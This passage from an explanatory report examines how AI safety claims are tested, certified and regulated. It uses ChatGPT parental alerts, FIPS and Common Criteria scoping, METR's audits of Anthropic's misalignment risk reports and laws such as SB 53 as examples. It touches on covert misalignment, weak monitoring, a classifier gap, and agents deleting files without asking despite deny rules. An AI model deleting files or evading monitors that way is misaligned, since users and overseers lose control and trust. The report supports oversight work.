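Testers can prevent many of these disputes by asking the company, before they start, specifically what has to be true for the protection to work and how long that can take. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* includes a general request for information before testing and a chance for the company to respond before publication. The three-hour wait came to light only at the second stage, after the tests were over.

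Each run then needs a record of its full configuration. For a hypothetical test of parental alerts, one record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surface, mode and plan | ChatGPT website, Chat, free plan |
| Account | Registered to a 14-year-old, created on 2 September, no earlier chats |
| Link to parent | Accepted 26 hours before the first message |
| Settings | All defaults, with a screenshot |
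| Model and time | Model name if shown, and the time of every message |
| Documentation | Saved copy of the help page from the same day |
| Location | Chicago |
| Result | No alert by email, text message or push notification within 72 hours |

The tester also has to confirm that the protection is active. Study mode is visible on the screen, but a parent can't see whether alerts are working until one arrives. OpenAI could add a button that sends a test alert. Until it does, testers can wait a full day after linking, well over "a few hours", and report results from newly linked accounts separately.

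Outside testers should test both the default configuration and the promised one. A teenager who signs up alone has no linked parent and gets no alerts, so testing linked accounts doesn't show how well that teenager is protected. For a public chatbot, the default is usually the website or app as a new user finds it. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), for example, names the default consumer models it used for its election questions. Testing the API is also useful if the company's promise covers it or other products depend on it.

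Testers could also use a planned set of accounts to distinguish between the explanations that Common Sense Media's results don't rule out. Two plans (free and paid), two linking times (one hour and one day) and three histories (none, ordinary and sensitive) make 12 configurations, so testing five accounts in each would require 60 accounts. If OpenAI alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of seeing no alerts from all five accounts in a configuration would be only about 3%.

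The sixty invented crises in such a test could delay OpenAI's reviewers in responding to a real one. Telling the company in advance would avoid this, but would also let it treat the test accounts differently. As a compromise, the testers could agree with OpenAI on the month and the number of accounts without identifying the accounts.

Before publishing, outside testers should give the company their complete records and enough time to repeat the tests. If the company names a condition they missed, they should rerun the affected tests under that condition. Its objection deserves more weight if it had already documented the condition, and more still if it publishes its own results for the configuration it considers correct. OpenAI named a specific condition and then documented it, but hasn't published alert rates for fully linked accounts. Even a perfect outside test couldn't establish why an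 alert failed, because that requires access to OpenAI's internal records.

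## Certification, audit and legal duties

An auditor with access to those records could find out why an alert failed, and parents could read a certificate in advance to see which accounts the promise covers. Security certifiers have tied certificates to particular versions and settings since the 1980s, so there is a long record of how well this works for products that keep changing.

### Certificates that name a mode or a configuration

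FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and a joint programme of NIST and its Canadian counterpart issues the certificate. The vendor must also publish a security policy for the module. Mozilla's notes on what appears to be the previous version of the standard include the requirement that this policy describe the "Approved mode of operation".

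In approved mode, a module uses only algorithms that the standard accepts, and only in the accepted way. Many modules can also run other algorithms, for instance to work with old equipment, so certificates often carry the condition "when operated in approved mode". If a customer runs the same module in another mode, the certificate does not cover how it behaves.

The certificate also lists the systems on which the laboratory tested the module. A customer may move an unchanged software module to another system, but the programme makes no statement about whether it works correctly there. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a security software company, tells organisations to check that the version they run matches the one on the certificate.

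FIPS 140-3 also requires a module to signal when a service uses an approved algorithm in the approved way, so a program calling the module can confirm it is getting the certified behaviour. Parents have no comparable signal for ChatGPT's alerts.

Common Criteria, an international standard that about 30 countries recognise, covers a wider range of products, including operating systems and firewalls. The vendor writes a "security target" that defines which part of the product is under evaluation, which security functions the vendor claims for it, and what the vendor assumes, such as a trustworthy administrator. Evaluators install the product according to a guide and test it in the resulting "evaluated configuration". The certificate applies only to the tested version in that configuration.

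The vendor can leave features out of the evaluation. A buyer who switches one on is no longer using the evaluated configuration, possibly without any on-screen warning. The certificate's assurance level describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the chosen part, not how much of the product that part includes.

### What the Windows NT rating covered

In the 1990s, the US government rated operating systems against an earlier standard called the Orange Book. Its C2 rating required a system to identify each user, control access to files and keep a record of security-related actions. Roughly speaking, version 3.5 of Microsoft's Windows NT met C2 only when it was disconnected from any network, but version 4.0 could meet it while connected. People often mistakenly apply the restriction to Windows NT in general.

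Windows NT 3.5 received the C2 rating in the summer of 1995, with a particular set of updates installed. Microsoft's documentation, *C2 Security*, says the evaluation covered "the base operating system", while networking was still under a separate evaluation. *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says Microsoft also left out some other components to save time, not because they would have failed. *Evaluation versus Certification* explains that the evaluation applied to particular hardware, which Microsoft listed in a report that customers could request. An ordinary office computer connected to a company network was therefore outside the evaluation.

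The evaluation of Windows NT 4.0 was much broader. It covered six roles, including a server that manages a network's accounts and a workstation that belongs to no managed network. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* confirms that the evaluation included both networked and stand-alone use. But NT 4.0 received its rating at the end of 1999, more than three years after its release and less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. Similarly, Microsoft had already released version 3.51 when version 3.5 received its rating.

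Copying the evaluated settings exactly did not give customers a certified system. Microsoft (2000) warns in its checklist that following it "does not make your installation C2-compliant". Following the checklist only matches the software settings to those the government evaluated. Certification was a separate judgement about the whole installation, including its hardware, applications and network.

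Some buyers missed this distinction. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that the chief information officer of the US Defense Information Systems Agency said she had approved Windows NT installations and was unaware of the conclusions of a report critical of the system's security. Asked about the vulnerability, she replied that the National Security Agency (NSA) had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system". The NSA had evaluated a product but had not certified any of her agency's installations. Although the terms were public, an experienced official took the rating to cover more than it did.

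### What happens to a certificate after an update

A new version of a FIPS module isn't covered until the programme adds it to the certificate or issues a new one. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes the procedures. If a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory can document that and ask the programme to add the new version to the existing certificate. A change that does affect security needs retesting, and a large one needs a full validation, which often takes more than a year.

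Under Common Criteria, the vendor analyses the effect of its changes, and the certifier decides whether they are minor enough to extend the certificate to the new version without another evaluation. A certificate can stay current through a series of minor changes if somebody examines each one.

The delay in certifying an update causes trouble when the update fixes a security flaw. A customer who must use certified software can keep the certified version with the flaw or install the repaired version before it is certified. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies, adopted a policy in 2025 that lets providers run patched versions of a certified module before the patch has its own certificate.

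Certificates can also lapse while the product stays the same. Keyfactor dates the transition away from FIPS 140-2, the previous standard, to 21 September 2026. Modules with only a FIPS 140-2 certificate then moved to a historical list, and federal agencies should not choose them for new systems.

### What an auditor inside the company can add

Certifiers check a product against terms the vendor helped write. An auditor with internal access can also examine evidence the company hasn't published, as a 2026 review of Anthropic's risk assessment illustrates.

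Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had previously rated this risk "very low". Its argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Anthropic acknowledges that such context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

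In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

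This endorsement is weaker than simple agreement with Anthropic would be. If the methods would have produced a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low, the rating is poor evidence that it is. METR's own reason could also stop applying if the next model is more capable, while good safeguards might still protect against that model.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody could have learned this by testing Claude through ordinary accounts. Readers of the review can't examine the examples, so they have to trust METR's interpretation.

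An auditor can also find plain errors. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether models could automate research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, supported it. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence.

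The terms of access affect how far readers can rely on an audit. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic commented, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved some of the methodology, but did not alter their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

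A developer under review can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Greater access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but the redactions left readers less able to check it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it also published a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic by considering it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

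METR was assessing catastrophic risk, but an auditor with the same access could check whether promises hold in each product mode. The auditor could read the unpublished system prompts, see which feature flags each group of users has, and check the logs for traffic that never reached a classifier. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that the company hadn't noticed earlier, according to the blog post, and Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The earlier rating had relied on this incomplete safeguard, and regular checks of the logs might have caught the gap sooner.

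### Laws against false or outdated safety statements

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires them to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model", including test results, and to give it to the authorities on request. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

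These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a formal request, but this provision doesn't directly penalise a false sentence on a public help page.

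California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers public statements, but only those about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer, defined as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and may not misstate whether they are complying. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

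The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The ban covers claims like Anthropic's that catastrophic risk is low, but METR's criticism alone would not establish a violation, since METR thought the claim was probably true. The ban does not cover promises about parental alerts or deleted files unless they concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Congress could also override the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced much state law.

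Ordinary promises fall under consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

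In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to a claim whose evidence was too narrow. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector's model was built to classify academic writing, and an independent test found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making claims about the product's effectiveness without reliable evidence at the time.

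The hypothetical assistant's promise to ask before deleting files would raise a similar problem, because version 4.2 of the editor extension broke it by accident. The company's good intentions would not be a defence, though the FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. It can obtain an order, and each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. State laws add other penalties, such as up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law.

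### What the laws require across modes and after updates

None of these laws requires a company to test every configuration.

| Source of the duty | Testing across configurations | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No general requirement | Documentation must stay current |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Tests should reflect the tools and harness of expected use | New assessment if a change undermines the earlier one |
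| SB 53 | No requirement | New report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Evidence must support the claim as consumers understand it | No set procedure, but the claim must still be true |

The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on updates. It is a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate that they meet the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must revise its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". More training, new tools or a new kind of use could do this. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed or remain at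 least as safe.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so each company largely sets its own threshold. The law concerns modified models, and adding a permission mode or changing the system prompt may not count as modifying the model. The faults in Claude Code's deny rules, for instance, would probably not have triggered a new report under SB 53 or a new assessment under the EU code.

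Section 5 comes closest to requiring tests across modes, because how much evidence a company needs depends on how it words its claim. If a company promises that a rule blocks an action "in every permission mode", evidence from one mode is not enough unless the company can show that the same code applies the rule in all of them.

### Certificates for products that change every week

If a certificate specifies the configuration that was evaluated, a buyer such as a hospital choosing a coding agent could compare it with its planned settings and ask the vendor about any difference before signing a contract. The certifier could also inspect code that the hospital never sees. If the certificate were legally binding, the vendor would have a reason to tell customers when an update took their configuration outside the certificate's terms.

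The main difficulty with certification is how quickly products change. Claude Code's version number rose by 68 in 66 days, from 2.1.246 on 25 August 2026 to 2.1.314 on 30 October. At that pace, a certificate that took a year to obtain would describe software about 375 versions old. Requiring certification before anyone could install an update would have kept Claude Code's users on versions with faulty deny rules for much longer.

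Mozilla had only Firefox's encryption library certified, so it could keep changing the rest of the browser. An AI company could likewise separate the code that applies permission rules from the rest of its agent and submit only that code for certification. It would then need to renew the certificate only when that code changed. The certificate could cover the promise that a deny rule blocks every call it matches, but not how well auto mode's classifier judges the remaining calls. For behaviour that depends on the model, a dated failure rate for a named configuration is more realistic than a certificate lasting several years.

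The effect on what companies publish is harder to predict. Section 5 punishes misleading claims but doesn't generally require a company to make any, so a cautious lawyer may recommend a vaguer help page. SB 53 counters this by making publication compulsory, but it lets developers decide how strong most of their commitments are. To comply with the law, Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its existing safety policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the new document as weaker and lacking binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

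A company that must comply with whatever it publishes has good reason to avoid commitments it might need to change within months, so readers learn less about what it intends to do. Regulators could reduce that incentive by listing properties that every company must report on, such as whether an agent asks before deleting files, and in which modes. A company could still report that its agent doesn't ask in unattended mode, but it would have to disclose this.
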